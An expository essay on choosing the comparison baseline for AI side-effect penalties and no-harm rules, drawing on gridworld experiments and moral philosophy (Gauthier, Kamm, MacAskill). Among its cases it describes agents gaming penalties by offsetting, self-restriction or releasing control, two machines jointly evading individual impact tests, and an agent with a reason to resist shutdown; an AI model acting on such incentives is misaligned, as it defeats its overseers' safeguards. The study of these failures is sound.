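The stepwise-inaction baseline can miss delayed damage. At step 2, the agent puts the vase on the belt, but the vase is still intact, just as it would have been had the agent done nothing at that step. At step 4 the vase breaks, but the agent is now doing nothing, so the vase breaks in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add inaction rollouts. At each step, a simulator runs the actual and baseline worlds forward with the agent doing nothing, and the penalty depends on how the two futures differ. If the agent loses 1 point whenever one future contains a broken vase and the other does not, it loses 1 point for lifting the vase and another for putting it back.

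| Baseline | Lifts the vase and leaves it | Lifts the vase and puts it back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | 50 | 33 |
| Initial-inaction | 32 | 49 |
| Stepwise-inaction, no look ahead | 50 | 50 |
| Stepwise-inaction, with look ahead | 49 | 48 |

The stepwise version removes the reason for offsetting because it penalizes the agent for each change only once, when the agent makes it. After that, the rescued vase is part of the baseline.

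### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues tested these predictions in gridworlds, small simulated rooms made of squares. Their agent kept a table estimating how much reward each action would bring in each situation. It trained for 10,000 episodes, acting less and less randomly over the first 9,000. They combined each baseline with three ways of measuring distance: how hard it is to return to the baseline state, how many states have become harder to reach on average, and how much the agent's ability to achieve other goals has changed. For each combination they tried eight values of β and kept the best. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

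In the sushi restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With either inaction baseline, the agent scored close to 1 under every penalty. With the starting-state baseline, it scored 0 under the two more sophisticated measures because it took the sushi off the belt. Under the cruder measure, difficulty of return, it avoided interfering only because the starting state was out of reach whatever it did. It always received the maximum penalty, so it had nothing to gain by taking the sushi.

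In the vase room, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, and the starting-state and stepwise-inaction baselines both did well. With the initial-inaction baseline, many of the penalties led the agent to offset and score 0. The exceptions were some versions of the penalty that counted only lost possibilities and ignored how long it took to reach a state. Since the agent could always put the vase back, lifting it lost nothing, and there was nothing to offset. With this baseline, every version that penalised gains as well as losses led the agent to break the vase.

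A no-harm rule also counts only losses, because harm cannot fall below 0. The vase's owner is better off when the vase survives, so the rule gives nobody a reason to destroy it. A rule that requires an agent to leave things as they would have been, such as a duty to restore a site, is more likely to give an agent such a reason. But even under a no-harm rule, the initial-inaction baseline allows the rescuer to smash the vase after saving it, because the earlier benefit offsets the later damage.

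These rooms were tiny, and the agent could use a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if it did nothing. The experiments show which incentives each baseline creates, but they don't show that anyone could calculate the baseline in a hospital or a city.

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, formally defined an incentive to interfere. An agent has one if some course of action earns more than doing nothing when the task reward is set to zero, leaving only the extra reward meant to discourage side effects. They tested an extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. Without a baseline, the agent interfered with the sushi once per episode, but it never did so when they excluded tasks that would have become impossible even if it had done nothing. With an approximate method that can handle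 larger rooms, adding this baseline reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05.

### Effects that arrive later

In the same work, Krakovna and colleagues recommended running inaction from the start instead of from the latest step, reversing their 2018 position. Looking ahead catches the damage from dropping a vase off a tall building, because the simulator predicts the breakage when the agent lets go. It fails when the task requires an action that will cause damage unless the agent later prevents it.

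In their example, an agent has to go to the shop. To leave the house it must open the door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the stepwise comparison, the agent receives the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Comparing with inaction from the start gives the agent a reason to close the door, because the door would have stayed closed and the vase intact.

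*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming version. A car accelerates towards its destination and then keeps a constant speed unless somebody intervenes. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing the road. The stepwise comparison penalises the car for the predicted collision when it accelerates, but gives it no reason to brake afterwards. It would probably even penalise braking, because braking departs from the default.

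The water plant example shows how this would apply to a person. Suppose the town can safely go without the doser for an hour, so the operator can prevent all illness by switching it back on at one o'clock. The table gives the harm from everything she does that night, and the last column adds up the harm at each step.

| What she does at one | Ill in fact | Harm, inaction since midnight | Harm, stepwise with look ahead |
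|---|---|---|---|
| Doses badly by hand | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Goes home | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Switches the doser back on | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The stepwise comparison uses the midnight forecast of 40 illnesses and counts all of them against her. Nothing she does at one o'clock can reduce that figure, so the comparison gives her no reason to stay. Without forecasts, it would miss the effect of switching off the doser. Comparing with inaction since midnight gives the sensible figure in every row because the comparison is made after the outcome is known.

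### When an agent should undo its own work

Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent reverses something it did earlier. Vika distinguishes effects that are part of the task from effects that merely accompany it. The agent's task was to save the vase on the belt, so it should not undo the rescue. Leaving the house open was only a side effect of going to the shop, so the agent should shut the door. The stepwise-inaction baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

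Vika proposes keeping the initial-inaction baseline and changing the task reward so that the agent earns it for as long as the vase is safe, rather than for lifting the vase. In the simplified example, suppose the agent earns 3 points for every step at which the vase is intact. Leaving the rescued vase alone then earns 60 points and loses 18, for a total of 42, while putting it back earns 9 and loses 1, for a total of 8.

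Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give three reasons for doubting this repair. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore damage that comes with completing the task. Many tasks have no point at which they are complete. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. They suggest instead using a diagram of causes and effects to forbid the agent from undoing the effects of reaching its goal, while leaving it free to undo other effects. They grant that this works only for tasks with a definite goal.

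A rule for people can state the distinction explicitly. A removal firm must close the doors it opens, but it must not carry the furniture back to the old house. The firm's contract specifies which effects are the purpose of the job, as a job description does for an employee.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests a compromise in which inaction starts at the beginning of a limited window. The agent would still have a reason to clean up after itself within that window, but no reason to reverse what it did long ago. Naiff and Goel point out that reversing an old change could do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. If a company drained a marsh thirty years ago and people have since built houses there, restoring the marsh would flood the houses. The drawback of the window is that damage appearing after it closes isn't counted. A window of one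 shift is probably long enough to judge a water-plant operator, but not a firm that buries chemicals.

Vika also considers restarting the comparison whenever the agent earns a reward. In the vase room, the new baseline would begin with the vase already safe, so putting it back would count as damage. This works if rewards are rare and each one marks a finished task. The equivalent for an institution would be to restart the comparison when someone accepts the job as done, after checking for damage that has yet to appear.

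### Paying to have fewer options

Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection in a 2020 comment on Vika's post. He argued that a penalty using the stepwise-inaction baseline makes an agent inconsistent over time, meaning it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices.

Suppose a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button and is penalized whenever its ability to reach a red button changes. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so it brings a higher penalty. A longer route stays farther from the red button, but the reward arrives later and is worth less. If the robot can disable its own ability to move south for a while, it may be able to take the short route without the red button ever coming within easy reach. The robot restricts itself only to change what it could have done, which makes nobody safer because it was never going to press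 the red button.

Armstrong's comment criticizes the stepwise version, but the argument applies equally to the starting-state and initial-inaction baselines. In both comparison worlds the robot stays where it began, and approaching the red button still changes what it can achieve. The argument therefore gives a drafter no reason to prefer one starting moment to another. The problem comes from measuring the agent's abilities instead of what happened to people. A rule that counts sick people is much less vulnerable to it than one that scores staff on how much damage they could do. Under the second rule, an employee could improve her score by handing back a key on the day of the audit.

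### When letting go causes the crash

Doing nothing is a poor comparison for anyone controlling something that is already moving. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The stepwise-inaction baseline allows the driver to spill coffee all over the car, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) point out in *SafeLife 1.0* that an agent driving a car may decide to take its hands off the wheel if it wants to disturb the world as little as possible compared with having done nothing at the latest step. This can happen when the rule counts every departure from the baseline, because it then penalises the driver for steering around a bend to stay on the road. A rule that counts only losses has the milder fault of being too lenient, since steering around the bend harms nobody.

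Starting the do-nothing comparison earlier often helps, because a driver who had done nothing all day would have left the car parked. But Lindner and colleagues note that an agent may take over from a human while the car is moving. In that case, doing nothing from the agent's first moment would also lead to a crash. Inaction from the start could likewise cause harm when a surgeon takes over halfway through an operation, or when a new operator starts work at a plant with a valve already stuck open.

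The natural fix is to compare the agent with simple, safe conduct instead of inaction. For the car, this could be following the road. Krakovna and colleagues found such conduct hard to define without tailoring it to each task, and Lindner and colleagues called defining it an open problem. A bus company has less difficulty, because it knows what its drivers do and can write "slow down, pull over and stop" into the rule. The comparison then depends on how good that instruction is, much as the duty baseline depends on the dosing manual. The instruction is less demanding than the duty baseline, because a driver who pulls over at the first sign of trouble has followed it but has not done her job.

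### The baselines in work of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled on one starting moment. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the stepwise-inaction baseline because that baseline avoids penalizing an agent repeatedly for one action and never penalizes inaction.

In one of the rooms Tong and colleagues tested, a vat with a person trapped inside blocks the agent's way. An agent trained only to reach its goal smashed the vat as a short cut, freeing the person in 98.7% of episodes. The rescue rate fell to 0.3% when they added the side-effect penalty, and rose to 99.8% when they also rewarded the agent for improving the trapped person's position. The penalty protected the vats as intended, but an agent that compares its actions with doing nothing incurs no penalty for leaving someone in the water. This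 is the neglect loophole from the previous section, and changing the moment at which inaction starts does not close it.

*RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising an agent for what it does and never for what it omits, but only if the agent is also rewarded for completing the task. Agents trained on the penalty alone learned to do nothing useful, and their success rate fell to zero in every training run.

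Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, also works one step at a time but replaces inaction with a safe default. The proposal is a form of insurance for AI agents that send emails, make payments and change records. Before each such action, the system calculates a charge:

charge = risk if the agent acts − risk if it takes the safe default, or 0 if that difference is negative

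Both risks are calculated as if the agent follows the same fixed policy afterwards. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is preparing the payment for someone to approve. The contract fixes these defaults in advance, so the agent's operator cannot look at the charge first and then pick whichever default makes it smallest. Any stepwise rule also creates a temptation to split one large action into many small ones. To counter this, Chen allows the charge to depend on the agent's accumulated exposure, such as all payments by one company within a set period. Ten small payments then incur the same total charge as one large payment, unless the company can route some of them through another firm.

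In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) return to a single comparison that runs from the start. They take the world as it is when the agent becomes available and ask what would happen if nobody deployed the agent.

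## Comparing with the agent never having been there

Imagining that an agent was never deployed removes more from the world than imagining that it did nothing. Suppose a friend promises to drive you to the airport and forgets. You miss your flight and end the day with a well-being of 40. With a taxi, you would have caught the flight and ended the day at 70. If your friend does nothing in the comparison world, you still wait for her and miss the flight, so the harm is 0. If she never existed, nobody promised you a lift and you booked the taxi, so the harm is 30.

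The absence baseline has three versions. In the widest, the agent never existed. This removes everything she ever did, including her promises, her old favours and the plans other people built on them, and it vacates every place she occupies, such as her job and her flat. A narrower version removes her from this occasion only. Her past stays as it was, so you are still on the doorstep, but nobody there can see her or ask her for anything. In the version for machines, nobody ever switched the machine on. This removes the machine's actions and people's reliance on them, but the machine and the people who built it still exist.

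The widest version removes other people's reliance on the agent, so it counts as harm some of the neglect that the inaction baseline misses. A water-plant operator who sleeps through her shift does a harm of 40, since a town that had never had an operator would have kept its old supply. In Immerman's case, your niece drowns at the beach while you ignore her. Your inattention counts as a harm because, without you, her parents would have watched her themselves or kept her at home. A stranger who walks past the same drowning child does no harm on this baseline, because she would have drowned without him too. The baseline distinguishes you from the stranger without any list of duties, based only on the fact that her parents gave up another arrangement because of you.

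### Gauthier's proviso

In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) puts the absence baseline at the foundation of a theory of justice. He tries to derive morality from a bargain that self-interested people would rationally accept. A robber who could bargain with his loot would get a better deal than he should, so Gauthier limits what people may bring to the bargain. He takes the limit from John Locke, who let people claim unowned things by working on them if they left "enough and as good" for others. Robert Nozick read Locke's condition as a ban on making other people's situation worse. Gauthier calls his own version the proviso.

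Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, quote what they consider Gauthier's clearest statement of the proviso: nobody may better her own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. Gauthier measures how I affect you from "the outcome that you would expect in my absence". The proviso therefore needs two comparison worlds, one without me to test whether I have worsened your situation, and one without you to test whether I have bettered mine through you. I break the proviso only if I have done both, and even then Gauthier excuses me if I had no other way to avoid becoming worse off myself. Hubin and Lambeth object that this excuse is disproportionate, since it would let me ruin you to avoid a trivial loss.

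Gauthier's example is a river with two fishermen. Suppose the one upstream dumps his waste in the water, and the catch downstream falls from 100 fish to 60. The downstream fisherman is 40 fish worse off than if the other man were not there. But the upstream fisherman would dump his waste even if nobody lived below him, so he gains nothing from his neighbour's presence and has not broken the proviso. Gauthier wants to stop people taking advantage of one another, and the polluter is merely indifferent. A water authority would have to drop the second comparison, between how the polluter fares with and without his neighbour, or its rule would not protect anyone downstream.

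Gauthier also uses absence to argue that people have a right to their own bodies, an argument Lehning (1990) sets out in *Right constraints?*. If everyone else were absent, I could still use my own powers, but I could not use theirs. Using my own powers therefore does not make me better off than I would be without other people. Using theirs does, and it worsens their situation by interfering with their own use. If I decline to use my powers for others' benefit, I fail to better their situation but do not worsen it. Lehning objects that people never agree to this starting point, although it shapes everything they agree to afterwards. They enter the bargaining with unequal talents, and the proviso protects the difference. An absence baseline gives anyone who would do well alone an advantage before the bargaining begins.

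### A machine that nobody switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use absence to restrain a machine that may be far more capable than its makers. They give it the following goal:

U = u − μR

This has the same form as the side-effect penalties of the previous section, with u for success at the task, R for the change to the world and μ for the weight of the penalty. The comparison is with the world in which the machine was never successfully turned on. They call the event of its starting X and the event of its not starting ¬X. One of their definitions of R is:

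R = the largest value, over all w, of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

V_w is a list of values for millions or billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The formula compares the probability of every possible list with the machine on and with it off, and R is the largest difference. If one list is 2% likely with the machine off and 7% likely with it on, and no other list differs by more, R is 0.05. Improvements count as much as damage. Armstrong and Levinstein would prefer to penalise only bad changes, but they see no way to define those in advance.

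For the comparison to make sense, the machine must have some chance of not starting. One proposal is to send the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. This also gives the machine's absence a definite and trivial cause. Without a specified cause, "the world without the surgeon" could be a world where she caught flu this morning, where the hospital dismissed her last year, or where she never studied medicine, and her patients fare differently in each.

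Removing an agent also changes countless things by accident. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a machine that gives an unpredictable voter apricots instead of biscuits, and the voter's mood then decides a very close election. They don't want to call this a large impact, because any small event could have swung the result, so they count only changes that someone could have predicted. Without such a limit, nearly everything that happened after a person's birth would count as changed by her absence.

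Another difficulty is that people will probably try again if their machine doesn't start, so the comparison world will soon contain the machine after all. Armstrong and Levinstein think designers could stop the machine from taking such attempts into account, but they do not work out the details.

Naiff and Goel put the never-activated world in the same category as inaction. The two are the same in a simulated room where nobody relies on the robot, but they differ once people rely on the agent. Suppose a hospital buys an alarm that monitors its patients at night, and sends the night nurses home. One night the alarm stays silent while 3 patients get worse. If the alarm does nothing in the comparison world, the same 3 patients get worse and the harm is 0. If nobody ever switched the alarm on in the comparison world, the hospital would have kept its nurses, who would have noticed all 3, and the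 harm is 3.

Testing machines one at a time can miss what they do together. Armstrong and Levinstein describe two machines, Alice and Bob, that aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob the other. Each machine's objective counts only worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser will miss whatever Alice does, so she can supply her coordinate without penalty. The same is true of Bob, and together they stop the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein propose this as a way to get useful work out of cautious machines, but two machines could also do damage this way while each passed its own test.

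### When the agent was not present at all

Johansson and Risberg first described Dark Knights and Birthday Night as counterexamples to the inaction baseline. In Dark Knights, Phil meets Bobby Knight on campus and asks the way to the library. Bobby is annoyed and chokes him. If Bobby had not choked Phil, he would have sent him to the library, the building on the left. If Bobby had done nothing, Phil would have tried the building on the right, where Bobby's equally aggressive brother Billy would have choked him. Birthday Night is the case of Catwoman's advice about golf clubs. She would otherwise have suggested a cheaper set, and if she had ignored Batman, he would have bought Robin a better one.

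With made-up numbers, the levels are:

| Person | Actual | Closest world without the act | Agent does nothing | Agent not present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phil | 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Robin | 70 | 55 | 80 | 80 |

The closest-world reading gives what Johansson and Risberg take to be the intuitive verdicts, that Bobby harmed Phil by 40 and Catwoman did not harm Robin. Comparing with inaction or absence reverses both verdicts, so that Bobby did not harm Phil and Catwoman harmed Robin by 10.

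When Johansson and Risberg concede that these opposite verdicts are defensible, they appeal to what would have happened if the agent had been absent. Billy would have put his hands round Phil's neck at the end of Phil's walk across campus, and Batman would have gone to the shop and bought the better clubs.

Imagining the agent gone probably makes the concession easier to accept. When we compare the choking with Bobby standing there in silence, it is hard not to think that he could have answered the question, whereas imagining an empty path does not prompt that thought. But changing the comparison leaves Phil no better off, and a rule that clears Bobby because of his brother will clear many other people. Hubin and Lambeth raise the same problem for Gauthier with the example of a cruel slave owner whose slaves would otherwise have belonged to a crueller one.

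Inaction and absence give the same result in these cases because the agent did nothing earlier that led to the events. Suppose instead that Phil came to campus only because Bobby had invited him. If Bobby is missing only from the path, Phil still meets Billy, and the harm is 0. If Bobby never existed, Phil spends the afternoon at home, at 80, and the harm is 40.

### Fifty units of credit

The widest absence baseline has a loophole that lets people offset new harms with past benefits to the same person. Suppose a patient's well-being would have been 20 without a certain doctor, who cured him and raised it to 70. Years later she injures him out of spite, and it falls to 50. He is still 30 better off than if she had never existed, so the formula gives 20 − 50 = −30, which counts as 0 harm. She could lower his well-being by another 30 without breaking the rule.

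The rescuer who saves a vase and then smashes it has a similar excuse, but his credit goes back only to the start of the job, while the doctor's goes back to her birth. The rule would allow her to offset her cure by returning her patient to 20, but she doesn't need to do so. It also gives the most useful agents the most room to do harm. For example, a hospital that has treated one family for three generations could carelessly injure several of them and still have left each of them better off than if it had never existed.

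In *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties*, Kamm explains when an earlier benefit makes a difference, as part of her account of why the duty not to interfere with people is stricter than the duty to help them. Someone you refuse to help loses only what she would have had through your help, whereas someone you attack loses what she has independently of you. This is true even if she depends on other people for it, as a patient on life support does.

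Kamm therefore uses different baselines for two people who switch off the same life-support machine. For the person providing the support, the baseline is the patient's condition before the support began. For an intruder, it is the patient's condition when the intruder arrives, with the machine running. Switching off the machine therefore usually counts as letting the patient die if the provider does it, and as killing him if the intruder does.

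The legal philosopher Michael Moore argued that on such a view rescuers could kill the people they had saved whenever they liked. Kamm replies with a case in which the helper's support ends at noon and the patient would then live until evening without it. If the helper kills him in the afternoon, she takes hours of life that she was not providing, and she is in the same position as any intruder. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, makes a similar distinction. Withdrawing aid is killing if the aid was already working, complete and able to sustain itself, but letting die if it still needed further contributions from the person who withdrew it.

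This defeats the spiteful doctor's excuse, because she had fully cured the patient, whose health no longer depended on her. To see where the baselines differ, suppose a second patient is at 70 only while a machine supports him and would drop to 20 without it. The last column uses Kamm's idea to measure harm, which goes beyond her own use of it.

| What happens | Level afterwards | Harm, inaction | Harm, agent never existed | Harm, Kamm's condition |
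|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor injures the patient she cured | 50 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The doctor switches off the machine she provides | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| A stranger switches off the same machine | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The doctor in the middle row may still have acted very badly. Kamm says that someone with a duty to save a life who starts to help and then stops has done wrong, even though she has only let the person die. If the provider of life support stabs the patient, Kamm counts it as a killing but gives it practically the same moral weight as letting him die, since he loses only the life that the support was giving him. Most hospitals will want a stricter rule against such violence.

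Applying her condition also requires a decision about who the agent is. If one nurse connects the machine and another disconnects it on the hospital's orders, Kamm treats both acts as the hospital's. If a rule instead treats the second nurse as a separate agent, he is a stranger to the patient, and the harm the rule counts rises from 0 to 50.

Private law avoids the doctor's excuse in a different way. *Loss Counterfactuals* (Teng, 2026) describes courts as asking whether the claimant is worse off than he would have been without the wrong. The comparison world therefore still includes the wrongdoer and everything she did rightly. Here it includes the cure but not the injury, so the loss is 20. Teng warns that courts seem to use different comparisons for different claims, with little theory behind them.

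### Harm by taking up a place

A tenant pays his rent and bothers nobody. If he had never existed, the landlord would have let the flat to a family who now live in a worse one. Their welfare is 50 and would have been 70, so on the absence baseline he harms them by 20. The inaction baseline gives 0, because he has done nothing to them since he moved in. The absence figure is harder to accept because he can't reduce it by behaving differently in the flat, only by leaving.

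Leo Katz suggested that an event is the result of a person's action if it would not have happened had that person never existed. Kamm objects with a case in which a woman is about to save somebody's life when a trendsetter comes by and refuses to help. The woman follows the trendsetter's example and lets the victim die. The victim would have lived had the trendsetter never existed. But Kamm argues that the trendsetter did not kill the victim, because all the victim lost through the refusal was help that the trendsetter might have given.

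Under Gauthier's second comparison, the tenant does not break the rule. If we remove the family, he still has his flat, so he gains nothing through them. Unfortunately, the same test permits the upstream fisherman's pollution, so a drafter cannot adopt it for the tenant's sake without also allowing the pollution.

The test also fails when people want to outdo each other. Hubin and Lambeth describe two farmers at opposite ends of a valley, Old McDonald, who farms well, and Young McDougal, who does not. Each would most like to be the better of two farmers, then to be the only one, and least of all to be outdone. McDonald is better off than he would be without McDougal, and McDougal is worse off than he would be without McDonald. McDonald has therefore violated the proviso by growing good crops on his own land, and would have to pay McDougal for permission to farm as well as he can. Hubin and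 Lambeth then move the pair to separate islands, where neither ever learns that the other exists. If their preferences stay the same, the harder worker still violates the proviso.

In their bounty-hunter case, a man has injured somebody, and the victim hires a hunter to bring him back for punishment. Nobody else would have found him, and the hunter makes a profit. She has bettered her situation by worsening his, yet she seems to have done nothing wrong. A defender of Gauthier could reply that the proviso applies only in a world where nobody has yet committed an injustice. That would exempt the hunter, but not McDonald, who has no earlier wrong to put right.

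A machine can have the same trouble as the tenant. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that news of an AI's actions might spread and influence economic policy or the future of AI research. A machine that had to avoid all such effects might be unable to do anything. They propose sealing it in a box so that people outside cannot tell whether it is on. The box is meant to make the world with the machine on resemble the world with it off, whereas other proposals for confining AI use a box to limit what the machine can do. They also exclude the machine's own electricity use from the facts they compare.

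Tenants and job applicants cannot live in boxes, but a rule can use the second device and list the effects that don't count. Losing a flat or a job to someone who obtained it fairly would be among the first entries. The list has to come from some view of what is fair, so with this repair the absence baseline is no longer free of moral judgements.

### Parents and children

Hubin and Lambeth notice that the "in my absence" comparison gives badly wrong results for parents. If either parent had never existed, the child would not have existed either. By this comparison, a father who abuses his daughter has left her worse off only if her life is now worse than no life at all.

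Some philosophers deny that the comparison makes sense, because a person who never exists has no level of well-being. The formula then lacks its first term, and the baseline gives no answer. Others set that level at zero, which gives an answer that nobody drafting a child-protection rule could accept. If the daughter is at 30 with this father, the harm is 0 − 30, which counts as 0, even though she would have been at 80 with a decent father. He could lower her well-being all the way to zero and the harm would still count as 0.

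If the rule removes the father only after her birth, she exists in both worlds and the comparison works again. This doesn't help when the complaint is about how a person came to exist. In *A Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* (Gardner 2015), Barbara deliberately selects an embryo that will have poor health, and it becomes Billy. Otherwise she would have had a different child or none. Another boy, Alex, would have existed in any case, but somebody caused him to have poor health. Alex is worse off than he would have been, but there is no healthier life to compare Billy's with. Many philosophers think this difference matters morally. Gardner still defends an answer based on harm, but it needs an account of harm that does not require Billy to be worse off than he would otherwise have been.

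The difficulty extends to old institutions. If nobody had built a certain railway in 1850, different couples would have met in the towns along it, and almost nobody living there today would have been born. A resident who complains about the noise therefore cannot say that she would have been better off if the railway had never existed.

### Limiting absence to the occasion

Removing the agent from a single occasion deals with both the spiteful doctor and the abusive father. If the doctor were absent on the day of the injury, the patient would be at 70 instead of 50, so the harm is 20. But to use this comparison, we have to decide when the occasion begins.

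Suppose a family friend once paid for an operation that raised a girl's well-being from 20 to 70. One morning he offers to take her to the beach, so her parents cancel the babysitter. At three o'clock she starts struggling in the water. He sees this and ignores it, and she survives with an injury that leaves her well-being at 50.

| When his absence begins | Her level in the comparison world | Harm |
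|---|---|---|
| Before his birth | 20 | 0 |
| Saturday morning, before his offer | 70 | 20 |
| Three o'clock | 50 | 0 |

If his absence begins before his birth, the rule excuses his neglect because of the operation. If it begins at three, her parents have already sent the babysitter away, so nobody is watching her and the neglect loophole returns. The rule gives a sensible figure only if his absence begins after the operation and before the parents began to rely on him. That date is easy to find here, but a family doctor's patients have relied on her for the same twenty years in which she has been curing them, so no single date falls after all the benefits and before all the reliance. The rule could instead use the date on which she accepted each task, though this suits an operation better than general care.

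Hubin and Lambeth identify a different drawback. Suppose two people who have often helped each other compete for some object. If the comparison is with the winner being absent only that day, winning counts as a harm, because the loser would have got the object. If the comparison is with the winner never having existed, the harm is probably 0, because the loser would also have missed years of help. Shortening the absence stops agents from using earlier benefits to excuse a harm, but it also makes ordinary rivalry between friends count as harm.

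Even if the comparison removes the agent only for a short time, the good she does on that occasion can still offset the harm. A surgeon who saves a man's life and steals his watch on the way out has left him far better off than if she had not been there. It is right to weigh the pain of the operation against its benefit, because the pain was necessary for the benefit. The theft was not part of the treatment, so anyone applying the rule has to judge it separately.

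Finally, the drafter must say why the agent is away. The water-plant operator's dosing mistake made 10 people ill. If, in the comparison world, she calls in sick an hour before her shift and nobody can replace her, 40 people fall ill and her mistake counts as a harm of 0. If she instead booked the night off a month earlier, her deputy is at the controls, 4 people fall ill, and the harm is 6.

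## Comparing with whoever would have acted instead

When the water-plant operator stays at home, either her deputy takes the controls or nobody does, and the comparison comes out differently in each case. The replacement baseline builds this uncertainty into the calculation. It asks how likely somebody else was to act in the agent's place, and how much damage that person would have done:

harm = L(agent) − p × L(replacement) − (1 − p) × L(nobody), or 0 if the result is negative

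L is the victim's loss, measured from the same level of well-being whether the agent acts, a replacement acts or nobody acts. The probability that a replacement acts is p. The last two terms together give the expected loss without the agent, which is the average of the losses with and without a replacement, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a landowner wants waste buried near a family's well. The family loses 10 units of well-being because of the contractor who takes the job. The only other bidder is more careless, and the family would have lost 12 units if that bidder had done the work. If nobody had taken the job, they would have lost nothing. If there was a 70% chance that the other bidder would have taken the job instead, the harm is 10 − 0.7 × 12 − 0.3 × 0 = 1.6.

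| Chance of replacement | Expected loss without this contractor | Actual loss | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 70% | 8.4 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 10.8 | 10 | 0 |

The harm reaches 0 when the chance of replacement is 10/12, or about 83%. Above that, the contractor has harmed nobody, although the family's water is just as bad as before.

At the water plant, a likely replacement instead increases the harm attributed to the operator. She made 10 people ill. Her deputy would have spared 6 of them, while an empty control room would have spared none. For each of those 6, the harm equals the chance that the deputy would have covered the shift. The total is 6 if he was certain to cover it, 3 if the chance was 50%, and 0 if nobody would have come. In general, a likely replacement reduces the harm attributed to someone whose work does damage that would not happen if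 the job were left undone, but increases it for someone whose work prevents damage.

### MacAskill on harmful careers

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) uses this comparison to decide which careers do the most good. His example is Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity. If she would save ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine, her taking the job saves one additional life a week. If she instead takes a well-paid job and donates most of her salary, almost all of those donations are additional, because her replacement in that job would probably have given very little.

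MacAskill then argues that it is often better to fund donations through a well-paid but morally controversial job than through an innocuous one that pays less. Suppose Sophie's best-paid option is to work as an engineer for a petrochemical company, whose emissions harm everyone slightly by speeding up climate change. Such jobs are competitive, so someone else would take the post if she refused it, and she has no reason to expect to cause more emissions than that person would. She might cause fewer, since she cares about the damage. Nobody is worse off if she takes the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off. MacAskill thinks that the world's poorest people would ask her to take it if they knew this.

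He compares her with Jim, from a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would have been killed anyway. Williams used the case against utilitarianism, but he too thought Jim should probably kill that person.

The petrochemical example works because emissions affect everyone, so a replacement would have harmed the same people. MacAskill acknowledges that a financial trader's case is different. Her speculation hurts poor families by making wheat prices less stable, but another trader would have bought and sold different things and hurt different families. Suppose she makes ten families worse off by 1 unit each, and her replacement would have made twelve other families worse off by 1 unit each. The formula gives a harm of 0 when applied to the total, because 10 is less than 12. But a rule that protects individuals must apply the formula to each person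 separately, which gives a harm of 10, since none of her ten families would have lost anything if the replacement had acted.

MacAskill therefore defends the trader by arguing instead that she foresees the harm but does not intend it. If she does less damage than her replacement would have done, she resembles someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. If she does as much or more, she needs to bring about a much greater good, as a pilot might by bombing a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. These are reasons to think a harm is justified, so a no-harm rule should treat them as exceptions that the trader has to argue for. If they were built into the baseline, the harm would not be counted at all.

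His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than whoever would have run them in his place. Anyone who holds that working for an immoral organisation is always wrong has to explain why people admire him.

MacAskill does not extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as those of hit men and child traffickers. He doubts that a morally sensitive person could bring herself to do such work, and he thinks the moral reasons against it are much stronger. But the replacement formula cannot distinguish these careers from Sophie's, because a hit man whose rival would have carried out the same contract leaves his victim no worse off, just as Sophie leaves the climate no worse off.

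### Integrity

A person might also refuse a harmful job because taking it would betray what she believes in. Williams gives the example of George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered work in a factory that makes them. If George declines, someone more zealous will take the job and produce more weapons. On the replacement baseline, George would do no harm by accepting and would probably prevent some. Williams thinks George's commitments still give him a strong reason to refuse.

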